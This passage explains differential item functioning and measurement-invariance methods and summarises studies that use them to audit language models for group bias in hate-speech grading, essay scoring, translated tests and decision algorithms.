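| High | 85 | 75 | 1.89 |

The odds of a yes are the number of yeses divided by the number of noes. At the middle level, the odds are 50/50 = 1 for the reference group and 36/64 = 0.56 for the focal group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.78. A ratio of 1 would mean the question works the same way for both groups.

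The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into one ratio. At each level, the auditor multiplies the reference group's yeses by the focal group's noes, divides by the number of people at that level, and adds up the results. The auditor then does the same with the reference group's noes and the focal group's yeses, and divides the first sum by the second. Since every level here has 200 people, that division cancels out:

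(20 × 88 + 50 × 64 + 85 × 25) / (80 × 12 + 50 × 36 + 15 × 75) = 7,085 / 3,885 ≈ 1.82

Among people matched on ability, the odds of a yes are 1.82 times as high in the reference group as in the focal group. Testing companies usually convert this odds ratio to another scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −1.41. The minus sign means the question is harder for the focal group.

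Under ETS's rules, an effect is negligible if it is smaller than 1 in either direction or not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is large if it is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other effects are moderate, including the one for this question. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in 1,000.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. With 300 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to −0.5, so the true effect could be negligible or large. An estimate from this sample would have to be below about −1.76 to count as large. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for large effects often misses DIF even in large samples.

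### When opposite effects cancel

Because the Mantel-Haenszel method averages over levels, it can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Consider another question:

| Matched level | Yes, reference group | Yes, focal group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 32 | 0.53 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| High | 80 | 68 | 1.88 |

Each group gets 150 yeses in total, and the combined odds ratio is exactly 1. But in the focal group, 12 high-ability people have lost a yes and 12 low-ability people have gained one.

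Unreliability alone would produce these figures if the model started from the same judgements for both groups but reversed one in five of its answers about the focal group at random. At the high level, it would keep 64 of the 80 yeses and turn four of the 20 noes into yeses, for a total of 68. An auditor who relied on the combined ratio would clear a model that is much less accurate for one group.

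Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. It predicts the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes:

log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × level + *b*₂ × group + *b*₃ × level × group

The ability levels are coded −1, 0 and 1, and group is coded 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If *b*₃ is zero, *b*₂ is the uniform gap in log-odds between matched people. A nonzero *b*₃ means the gap changes with ability. In the first table, the focal group's log-odds are about 0.6 lower at every level, so *b*₂ is about −0.6 and *b*₃ is close to zero. In the second table, *b*₂ is zero. Each step up in ability raises the log-odds by 1.39 in the reference group but only 0.75 in the focal group, so *b*₃ is −0.63.

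Both methods normally match people on their total scores. Item response theory instead estimates each person's level, *θ* (theta), from the whole pattern of answers. In a common version, the probability of a yes is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The difficulty, *b*, is the ability level at which a person has an even chance of a yes, and the discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance rises around that point. If the groups differ only in *b*, the whole curve shifts, which is called uniform DIF. If they differ in *a*, one group's curve is flatter, which is called non-uniform DIF. If *a* is 1.5 for both groups and *b* is 0 for the reference group and 0.4 for the focal group, the odds ratio is *e*^0.6 ≈ 1.82 at every ability level, which is the combined ratio from the first table. On this question, someone from the focal group needs 0.4 units more ability for the same chance of a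 yes, much as the recruiters in the original screening example demanded more of group B.

Item response theory connects with the levels of invariance if we treat a yes as a hidden continuous score that has passed a cut-off. Meredith notes that, with a single construct and normally distributed residuals, the two groups' curves are the same only if the hidden score is strictly invariant. A lower intercept shifts the curve, while either a larger residual variance or a smaller loading flattens it. An auditor who sees a flatter curve therefore cannot tell whether the model gives the focal group less credit for ability or answers more erratically about its members, and again has to resubmit the same applications to find out.

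### Anchors

Biased questions can distort the total score that the auditor uses to match people. Suppose six of the 20 questions each lower a group B applicant's chance of a yes by 10 percentage points. Group B's totals are then 0.6 lower on average than they should be, and an applicant from group B with 12 yeses is about as able as one from group A with 12.6. When the auditor matches applicants on their totals, those from group B do slightly better than those from group A on the 14 fair questions, so these questions seem to favour group B, and the six unfair questions seem less unfair than they are.

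To reduce this problem, an auditor can test all the questions for DIF, leave the flagged ones out of the matching total, and test all the questions again. Psychometricians call this refinement or purification. Zwick found that it makes DIF easier to detect when most of the biased questions disadvantage the same group, but can make DIF harder to detect when the biased questions are balanced between groups. She advises using refinement when nobody knows the pattern in advance. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) also concluded from a simulation study, *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF*, that refinement does not always improve accuracy.

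The questions that remain in the matching total are called anchors. They can also put two groups on a common scale when other questions work differently in each group. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both approaches to check whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. They explain that a common scale requires full or partial invariance, and that under partial invariance only some of the questions have to work the same way in both groups. If the anchors themselves disadvantage one group, the auditor will match the wrong people.

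Borsboom discusses a case in which five teams used different methods to look for bias in the same patients' answers to the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning. Some patients spoke English and others Spanish. All five teams agreed on only nine of the 21 questions, judging five fair and four biased. English speakers found it easier to name the season, the state and the city. Spanish speakers found it easier to repeat a phrase, which in English was the tongue-twisting "no ifs, ands, or buts". One team built its anchors around the five questions that all the teams judged fair, but another team's method flagged one of the other anchors as biased.

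Over the whole examination, the biases cancelled and the total score was almost unbiased. Deleting the four agreed questions could have made the total more biased, since three of them favoured English speakers. Refinement avoids that risk because it removes flagged questions only from the matching total, not from the test. Borsboom accepts that cancellation may be good enough for comparing group averages. But the biases cancel only across a population, which does not help a patient whom the test misdiagnoses because of the language they speak.

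### Differential functioning and bias

Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for a question to be biased. A question may show DIF because it also depends on a quality, other than the main construct, that one group has more of. In a small sample of well-educated Californians in their fifties, Meredith found that men and women differed on a test of general information even after he allowed for their broader abilities. He attributed the difference to the men having had more education.

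In the screening example, the lower scores for clarity of writing could have the same kind of explanation. Perhaps more people in group B learned English as adults and write it less fluently than equally able people in group A. The model would then be measuring a real difference, and the company would have to decide whether the job requires fluent written English. A translator probably needs it, but if the job is repairing lifts, the company has chosen the wrong criterion and will turn away good mechanics even if the model scores their writing accurately.

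## What have these tests found in language models?

Psychometricians developed these tests for exams, where people answer the questions and an auditor checks the questions for bias. A language model can take any of three roles in this setup.

| Role of the model | What the audit compares | Typical groups | What the audit tries to hold equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Scores for texts | Writers' first languages, or the people a text attacks | The quality or hatefulness of the text |
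| Test-taker | Answers to questions | Two language versions of a test, or humans and models | Overall ability |
| Predictor | Decisions about people | Race, sex or age | The legitimate grounds for the decision, or the actual outcome |

When a model grades, it is the measuring instrument, so a failure of invariance is a fault in the model. When a model takes an exam, differential item functioning (DIF) is primarily a finding about a question. When a model makes predictions, the auditor examines each decision as if it were an exam question.

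*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* covers models that score or predict. It defines bias as differential functioning between subgroups, such as different scores for people who are equal on the construct being measured, or different accuracy across subgroups. Under this definition, a model that is equally harsh towards everyone is not biased, even though differences in harshness between models can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared essay graders whose scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

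### Hate speech with one word changed

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models as graders of hatefulness using HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 short statements labelled hateful or not. It includes 421 templates (325 hateful, 96 not) that appear once for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The versions of each template are identical except for the group, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate how hateful each one is.

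All four models did well by the usual standard, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful statements they flagged and the share of harmless ones they did not flag. They scored between 0.953 and 0.966.

For each template, Wang and Song took a group's error and subtracted the average error for the other six groups. If a model misses the statement about women and the statement about one other group, the excess for women is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A group's excess rate of misses is the average of these differences over the hateful templates.

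| Model | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 |

Only MiniMax's excess could be due to chance. Hy4 missed about 10% of the hateful statements about women (32 statements), but about 1.5% of the same statements about the other groups. It also missed statements about immigrants more often, by 2.9 percentage points.

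Erratic answers are an unlikely cause. If a model's answers about women were more erratic, it would also wrongly flag more harmless statements about women, and neither Hy4 nor DeepSeek did. Hy4 also tended to miss a statement and its misspelt variants together. The correlation between its errors on such pairs was 0.55, whereas unrelated errors would give a correlation near zero.

Matching the templates also removed some apparent bias. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group, but on identical templates the excess was only 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Flagging these slurs still silences people who use them among themselves, but that is a different fault from judging the same sentence differently depending on which group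 it mentions.

### The models' reasons

Each model gave a short reason with its verdict. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of "a specific individual", but described the same sentence about trans people as aversion to them "as a group".

Wang and Song used a program to search the models' reasons for such phrases. Hy4 got 30 templates wrong for women but right for other groups. In 22 of them, its reason for the version about women was that the statement was personal or did not attack a group, while its reason for another group's version cited protected status. The same contrast appeared in nine of DeepSeek's 16 such templates and four of GLM's six.

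The original prompt did not define hate speech, so the excess for women might have come from incomplete instructions. Wang and Song therefore added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess remained in both models, though it fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek. Either fall could be chance. DeepSeek's results are compatible with anything from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have helped considerably or not at all.

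Hy4 did use the definition in another case. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 statements that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants.

Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its verdict, and they treat the reasons as criteria that the model presents to its users. The 26 errors that all four models shared are another reason for caution. If the models had erred independently, they would have shared about three. In 24 of the 26 cases, the models labelled abuse as hateful when HateCheck does not, because it targets an individual or an unprotected group. One example is "She should be killed."

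GLM therefore called that sentence hateful, yet it dismissed a threat to murder "that woman" as frustration with an individual. If the reason was that the threat targeted an individual, GLM should have dismissed both. The errors shared by all four models seem to reflect a different definition of hate speech from HateCheck's, since random mistakes would rarely coincide in all four.

### Which kind of failure is it?

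A learning failure fits the results best. Once the prompt contained the definition, the written target was sound with respect to women. The models could also follow it, because they judged the same sentences correctly when they were about other groups.

However, a model's target comes from its training as well as the prompt. If the people who labelled training examples treated abuse of women as a personal matter, the developers taught the models to do the same, and the original fault was a specification failure. In 2021, models trained specifically to detect abuse already had about twice the error rate for women. Wang and Song suggest looking for a common cause in training data, the weight developers give different groups, and institutions' definitions of abuse.

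The templates may also not be equally hateful for every group. "That woman" is an everyday way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. This might explain some of the misses, but not why Hy4 accepted "Women are just so sickening." The test sentences are also short, artificial and in English, and all four models come from Chinese companies, so the gap may be larger or smaller in ordinary posts or in other models.

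### Machine-scored English tests

A school essay or spoken answer has no identical counterpart from another group, so the auditor has to match pupils some other way. In *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 US pupils learning English. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict human raters' scores from transcripts of the pupils' answers. They divided the pupils into ten levels by their reading, listening and writing, and compared Spanish speakers with nine other language groups at each level.

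In grades 9 to 12, the human scores differed by an average of 0.196 standard deviations between matched groups, which counts as moderate differential item functioning (DIF). BERT's scores differed by 0.025 more, so nearly 90% of the gap in its scores was already present in the human scores it was trained to predict. BERT was given only transcripts, so accents could not have affected its scores directly. But if raters reacted to accents, and pupils with different accents also worded their answers differently, BERT could have learned to reproduce the raters' reactions from the wording.

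If the raters were unfair, most of BERT's gap was a specification failure. It is less clear that they were unfair, because pupils who read, listen and write equally well may still differ in how well they speak, which was the skill being assessed. In grades 9 to 12, speakers of nearly every other language did better than matched Spanish speakers. Either lenient scoring or better spoken English could explain this.

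The amount of training data may matter too. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) found no bias against English learners in the scoring of science tests when the training set was large enough, but possible bias when it was small. This pattern suggests a reliability failure.

Essay scoring has a similar matching problem. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had a version of Google's Gemma 3 score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Trained raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to those with East Asian ones.

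Three bands are too few to show that equally good essays received different scores. The medium band covers human scores of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Suppose 20%, 30% and 50% of the German speakers' essays in this band have those scores, and the Japanese speakers' percentages are the reverse. A perfect grader would then give averages of 3.15 and 2.85. Such an imbalance is plausible because raters put 61% of all German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers'. The public data contain only the bands, so nobody can use them to check how much of the gap would remain after closer matching.

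Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, avoided the problem by adding spelling mistakes, Spanish words or mixed Spanish and English phrases to 5,875 school essays without changing their content. They had GPT-4o score each original twice and each altered version once, and prompted it to judge content and ignore language errors.

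The difference between the two scores for an unchanged essay provides a baseline. The model is penalising the language if altered essays score lower on average than the baseline predicts, and it has become less precise if their scores move further from the original in both directions. GPT-4o's scores showed both effects. Among the weakest quarter of essays, replacing 40% of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones raised one essay's score from 0.15 to 0.60 and lowered another's from 0.45 to 0.

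The average penalty suggests a learning failure, because the instruction was sound and GPT-4o did not fully follow it. The extra scatter suggests a reliability failure. But real bilingual pupils may not write like the altered essays, and the spelling changes affected up to 80% of words, which would make an essay hard for anyone to read. Each altered version was also scored only once, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o reacted consistently to particular wordings or would have scored the same version differently a second time.

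### When the model sits the exam

People often judge how well a model serves speakers of different languages by giving it a translated test. The comparison is fair only if translation doesn't change how hard the questions are relative to one another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) examined this with about 100 models and two tests, one of 250 school maths problems in 11 languages and one of 400 multiple-choice questions in seven.

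The groups here are language versions of a test, and each model is given all of them. Most models may still be weaker in Swahili than in English, which would make every question look harder in Swahili. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. If the anchors are on average 1 unit harder in Swahili, a question that is 2.5 units harder has an unexplained shift of 1.5. That shift would lower a model's chance of answering the question correctly from 50% to 18%.

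On average across the ten other languages, 48.3% of the tested maths questions showed significant DIF compared with English. The rate ranged from 34% to 63% and was highest in Swahili and Telugu. On the multiple-choice test, the average was 31.8%, and the highest rate was 69%, in Swahili. For questions with significant DIF on either test, the chance of a correct answer rose or fell by about 38 percentage points.

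The 48.3% leaves out the anchors, which were chosen for their stability. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36% of all the maths questions did. Many public models are variants of a few base models, so 100 of them may provide less evidence than 100 unrelated test-takers would. All the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the largest models.

A question may shift because it was badly translated, which is a fault in the test, or because the models have trouble with correct wording in that language, which is a reliability failure. DIF does not distinguish between these causes, but a bilingual reviewer can use it to choose which questions to read. Until someone has reviewed those questions, a lower score in Swahili is weak evidence of how much worse a model serves Swahili speakers.

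Other researchers treat humans and chatbots as the two groups. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave six chatbots a 22-question chemistry test that 931 pupils had taken. They used logistic regression to flag ten questions on which pupils and chatbots with similar totals on the other questions performed differently. On one of the ten, 92% of chatbot answers were correct, compared with 43% of pupils' answers. On another, 48% of chatbot answers and 92% of pupils' answers were correct.

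To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen people in place of the chatbots. This check cannot make up for the small number of chatbots, because the analysis counted 20 attempts by each of six chatbots as 120 test-takers. *Position* (2025) raises the more basic question of whether a human test measures the same construct in a model.

### From questions to decisions

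A predictor usually makes one decision about each person, so there are no other questions from which to calculate a matching total. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, replace the total with a "fair" variable, meaning whatever may legitimately influence the decision. An algorithm shows differential algorithmic functioning if

Pr(*D* = 1 | *W*, group A) ≠ Pr(*D* = 1 | *W*, group B)

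where *D* is the decision and *W* the fair variable. In other words, people with the same legitimate claim have different chances of a yes. As with DIF, the difference can be uniform or non-uniform.

Suk and Han adapt the Mantel-Haenszel method and logistic regression by replacing ability with *W*. They also offer a method based on residuals, which are the differences between the actual decisions and those predicted from *W* alone. A difference between the groups' average residuals is evidence of uniform differential functioning, and a difference between their average squared residuals is evidence of non-uniform differential functioning.

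The example is an algorithm that decides which US kindergarten pupils should repeat a year. It is a random forest, a conventional prediction model made of many decision trees, trained on data from 11,532 pupils. The fair variable combined six test scores in reading, maths and general knowledge. The algorithm held back any pupil whose predicted risk exceeded a cut-off, and the cut-offs tested ranged from 0.25 to 0.50.

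The proportion of pupils held back differed by sex, race, ethnicity and poverty at every cut-off. Among pupils matched on test scores, differences by sex, race and ethnicity were significant at cut-offs up to 0.40 but not above that. Suk and Han conclude that a cut-off above 0.40 can eliminate the algorithm's differential functioning. But fewer pupils are held back at higher cut-offs, which makes differences harder to detect, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a loss of statistical power.

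The result also depends on which fair variable *W* the auditor chooses. In the earlier health-care example, a programme accepts everyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,000, which corresponds to 7 points of illness for white patients and 10 for Black patients. The programme passes if the auditor chooses cost, because patients with equal costs get the same decision. It fails if the auditor chooses illness, because it accepts white patients with 8 points of illness and rejects Black patients who are equally ill.

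The method can therefore expose a specification failure, but only if the auditor matches people on the intended target rather than the written one. Suk and Han leave the choice of fair variable to people who know the subject, and warn that an algorithm with differential functioning is only potentially unfair. Their paper *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (2024) extends the method to combinations of groups, such as race and sex together.

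### Running sums of errors

Suk and Han's test requires the auditor to name the groups in advance. The FairTree method (Debelak, 2026) searches for the groups, and also tries to determine whether a model's errors about a group lean in one direction or are merely scattered. It needs a prediction and a correct answer for each person, along with facts such as age.

Suppose two models predict exam marks for eight people, sorted from youngest to oldest. An error is the predicted mark minus the actual one.

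| Person, youngest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided model: error | +3 | +1 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Running sum of errors | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Scattered model: error | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Running sum of errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Running sum of squared error minus its average of 5 | −4 | −8 | −12 | −16 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

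The lopsided model overrates the younger four and underrates the older four. Its running sum of errors climbs to 8 and falls back to zero, peaking where the model switches from overrating to underrating. Both models' errors average zero here. If they didn't, FairTree would subtract the average first. FairTree uses this sum to test for statistical bias.

The scattered model is right on average at every age, so its running sum of errors stays near zero. But its errors are larger for older people, so the running sum of squared errors, which tests for variance, falls to −16 before it recovers. If FairTree has found a shift in statistical bias, it subtracts each side's average error before squaring, so that the shift does not also count as variance. For the lopsided model, the remaining errors are all +1 or −1, so their squares are equal and the running sum of squares stays flat.

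FairTree judges whether a peak could be chance by dividing the peak's height by the standard deviation of the values summed and by the square root of the number of people. Chance alone produces a result above 1.358 about one time in 20. With 80 people and the same pattern of errors, the lopsided model would score 4.0. FairTree tests every recorded characteristic, correcting for the number of tests. It then splits people at the clearest break and repeats the process within each part, producing a tree of subgroups.

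In simulations with 500 people, this method correctly identified a difference in statistical bias alone 89% of the time, in variance alone 83% of the time and in both 80% of the time. It was less reliable for smaller groups, detecting a quarter-point difference in 91% of trials when the affected group had 100 members but only 32% when the group had 50. It could also attribute a difference to the wrong characteristic. When a grader penalised one essay topic and boys and girls tended to choose different topics, the method singled out the topic in only 66% of trials.

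Debelak then used FairTree to test a random forest that predicted from US census records who earned more than $50,000 a year. Debelak added 0.35 to the predictions for everyone under 25, which created statistical bias, and added random noise to the predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week, which created variance. The test also included education, which Debelak did not manipulate, to see what FairTree would find, and a shuffled copy of age as a control.

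FairTree flagged age, working hours and education, and correctly ignored the shuffled copy. But it labelled all three as differences in both statistical bias and variance, although Debelak had planted only one kind of fault in each of the first two. A slower version, which shuffles the records repeatedly instead of using running sums, labelled the planted faults correctly but still labelled education as a difference in both. Debelak suggests that even trivial differences become statistically significant in a sample of about 9,000 people.

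The education result is the only natural finding, and it does not show that the model was less reliable for some people. FairTree's variance is the spread of errors across people, so it includes outcome noise and consistent mistakes about individuals as well as answers that would change on a second run. With a yes-or-no outcome, the spread also depends on how evenly a group is divided. Suppose half of the people in one education group are high earners and only 5% in another, and nothing else distinguishes high earners from the rest of their group. The best possible predictions would then leave an error variance of 0.25 in the first group and about 0.05 in the second, so a model that gave the same answers on every run would still appear less reliable for the first group.

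## What can invariance tests not settle?

An invariance test compares people from two groups who are equal on the construct being measured, so its result depends on how the auditor decides who is equal. Usually the auditor has only the suspect scores to judge this by. Removing flagged questions from the total score used to match people helps when a few questions are biased, but not when most are biased in the same direction.

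### When every question is biased

Suppose a screening model makes five yes-or-no judgements about each applicant, all of which depend equally strongly on ability. Groups A and B are equally able, but the model lowers the log-odds of a yes by 0.6 for group B on every judgement. If an applicant from group A has a 50% chance of a yes, an equally able applicant from group B has about a 35% chance.

The auditor sees only the answers, and a real difference in ability would produce the same ones. If group B's ability were 0.6 units lower and the model had no bias, every pattern of answers would be exactly as common as it is now. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) therefore finds nothing. If the model treats the groups alike on one of the five questions, the result is worse than nothing:

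| | Effect on group B, questions 1 to 4 | Effect on group B, question 5 | Group B's average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five biased questions: the truth | −0.6 | −0.6 | Same as group A's |
| Five biased questions: an explanation that fits equally well | 0 | 0 | 0.6 lower |
| Four biased questions: the truth | −0.6 | 0 | Same as group A's |
| Four biased questions: an explanation that fits equally well | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 lower |

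In the last row, the only fair question seems to favour group B.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, show that no amount of data can separate the two kinds of explanation without a further assumption. Their method picks the explanation with the smallest total effect on the questions, ignoring signs. In an example with four biased questions, the true effects add up to 2.4 and the false ones to 0.6, so the method would choose the false ones. When all the questions depend equally on ability, the method is sure to pick the true explanation if more than half of them are free of DIF. They consider that condition reasonable for school exams, where the makers expect to find a few faulty questions and revise them.

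The assumption that bias affects only some of the judgements is less reasonable for a language model than for an exam. Different people may write an exam's questions, but here one model makes all five judgements from the same application, and a prejudice that affects one could easily affect the rest. *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) lists widespread DIF in one direction among the field's unsolved problems. It recommends that researchers report when different reasonable assumptions lead to different conclusions, instead of choosing the version that fits the data best.

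### What an outside criterion adds

A measure of ability that does not come from the model can show whether a gap in scores reflects a real difference between the groups. If the company gave all the applicants a month's trial and the two groups did equally well, group B's lower scores would have to come from the model. In the health-care case, the independent measure was signs of uncontrolled illness, which were needed because the cost records alone did not reveal a problem.

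The criterion may itself be flawed. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, point out that the choices of what to measure and when to measure it are both partly arbitrary. Output in the first month and promotion within five years could rank the same people differently. Supervisors' ratings are easy to collect, but supervisors may share the prejudice the auditor is looking for. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) similarly argues that when a language model labels texts, close agreement with human labels does not establish that the model measures the intended concept.

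Even an unbiased criterion can mislead if it is imprecise. Suppose ability averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with the same spread. The model's score and a later job rating are both unbiased, but within each group, half of the variance in each measure is due to chance. Among people who scored 60, the average job rating is 60 for group A and 55 for group B, so the model seems to overrate group B. But among people with a job rating of 60, the average score is 60 for group A and 55 for group B, so the model seems to underrate group B. Both patterns appear in the same data, even though the model gives equally able people the same score on average.

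This happens because an unusually high result is partly due to luck, and a result of 60 is more unusual in group B. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts report that minority groups often do worse in college or at work than their ability test scores predict, and that some researchers have taken this as evidence of bias against the majority. They object that the same data may suggest bias against the minority if people are matched on performance instead of test scores. The contradiction disappears if the job rating measures ability without error and the auditor matches people on the rating, because people rated 60 would then have an average score of 60 in both groups. An outside criterion is therefore most useful when it is more accurate than the score it checks and does not share that score's likely biases.

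### When a difference belongs in the test

An auditor with a sound measure of ability may still find DIF that nobody should remove. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 English and maths questions written for US school exams. They trained language models to predict each question's DIF from its wording, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. They compared eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, or pupils with and without disabilities.

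Many of the influential words named things the exams were supposed to test, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation". Questions containing "summarize" tended to favour girls. Maeda and Lu suggest that, among students with the same total score, girls may write better and boys do better on the other questions. Only the writing questions stand out, because there are fewer of them.

An invented exam with 16 reading questions and four writing questions shows how this happens. Take girls and boys who all score 12 out of 20:

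| | Reading questions right (of 16) | Writing questions right (of 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 8.8 (55%) | 3.2 (80%) | 12 |
| Boys | 9.6 (60%) | 2.4 (60%) | 12 |

Girls score 0.8 marks higher than boys in writing, and boys score 0.8 marks higher than girls in reading. But the gap is 20 percentage points on each writing question and only five on each reading question, so a DIF test is much more likely to flag the writing questions. Deleting them would make the exam a worse measure of English.

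The study is weaker evidence about any particular word. The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the pair of groups, and some of the words they relied on, such as "a" and "for", look like noise. Maeda and Lu also warn that the links are correlations. If "read the following story" goes with DIF, the cause may be the story rather than the phrase. Some of the links may also be unfair, since names such as "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour White students, and it is hard to see why an exam should depend on them. The question writers had followed fairness guidelines, which removes many of the worst cases in advance. Nobody screens a language model's judgements in that way, so a larger share of their DIF could be unfair.

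Better matching can solve part of the problem. Wallin and Huang show that matching people on a single total can create DIF even when every question works the same way for people with the same combination of skills. If the auditor matches girls and boys on reading and writing separately, and the gap on the writing questions disappears, a real difference in writing explains it. Assuming the wrong shape for a question's curve can also create DIF. Wallin and Huang describe an analysis of the international TIMSS exams in which some of the DIF between countries disappeared once the researchers allowed the curve to be asymmetrical.

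Matching people on more skills does not show which skills should count. Exam boards can consult a blueprint that sets out what the exam should cover. An employer who asks a language model for the "strongest" applicants has no such document and cannot get one from a statistical test.

### Equal treatment with unequal errors

Suppose the auditor has settled what the score should measure, and the model passes every test of invariance. Equally able people then have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. Many people also expect a fair screen to be about as accurate for one group as for another. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts call this second property selection invariance, and it requires four rates to be equal across groups:

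| Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of able people whom the screen accepts |
| Specificity | Share of unable people whom it rejects |
| Positive predictive value | Share of accepted people who are able |
| Negative predictive value | Share of rejected people who are unable |

If ability is normally distributed with the same spread but different averages in two groups, a screening test with full measurement invariance cannot also have selection invariance. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are higher in the group with the higher average, while specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the other group.

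One of their examples uses two levels of ability, 1 and 2. The job requires an ability above 0, so everyone can do it. In the lower group, 80% of people have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2, and in the higher group these shares are reversed. Each person's score is their ability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the screen accepts scores above 0. In both groups, it wrongly rejects 16% of people with an ability of 1 and 2% of those with an ability of 2.

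For the lower group, the overall rate of wrongful rejection is 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 13%. For the higher group, it is 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 5%. The screen treats people of equal ability the same, yet an able person from the lower group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected, because more of that group's able people are close to the cut-off, where random error is most likely to change the result. Unable people from the higher group also tend to be nearer the cut-off, so more of them get in by luck.

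In simulations where the groups' averages were one standard deviation apart, sensitivity differed by 5 to 10 percentage points between the groups. Positive predictive value differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable.

A later paper by one of the three authors, Heesen and Romeijn's (2022) *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, found that the original had an inequality backwards for groups whose abilities differ in spread. Suppose the job requires an ability of 50 and both groups average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 20 in the other. The wider group has the higher specificity, whereas the original formula implied that the narrower group would. The wider group's unable members average about 13 points below the requirement, compared with about 5 in the narrower group, so they are less likely to get in by luck.

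The result for groups with equal spread stands, and Heesen and Romeijn extended it to many distributions besides the normal one. The screen need not produce a score, as long as the chance of acceptance rises with ability, so the result also applies to a language model that answers only yes or no. In the general version, sensitivity can be equal only when the upper tail of the distribution is exponential.

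### The same conflict in machine learning

Computer scientists reached a similar result in 2017, in papers by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. Heesen and Romeijn say they presumably did not know of the earlier work. The computer scientists' argument relies only on the proportion of able people in each group.

Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A are able, compared with 20 of 100 in group B, and a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% in both groups. In group A, the model accepts 40 able people and 10 others, so 80% of those accepted are able. In group B, it accepts 16 able people and 16 others, so 50% are. An employer who wants the same percentage of accepted people to be able in both groups has to give up equal sensitivity or equal specificity.

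The 2008 theorem requires equal treatment at every level of ability, which is a stronger requirement than the machine-learning version's. Its conclusion is also stronger, because all four rates generally differ, whereas the machine-learning version allows a model to keep two of them equal.

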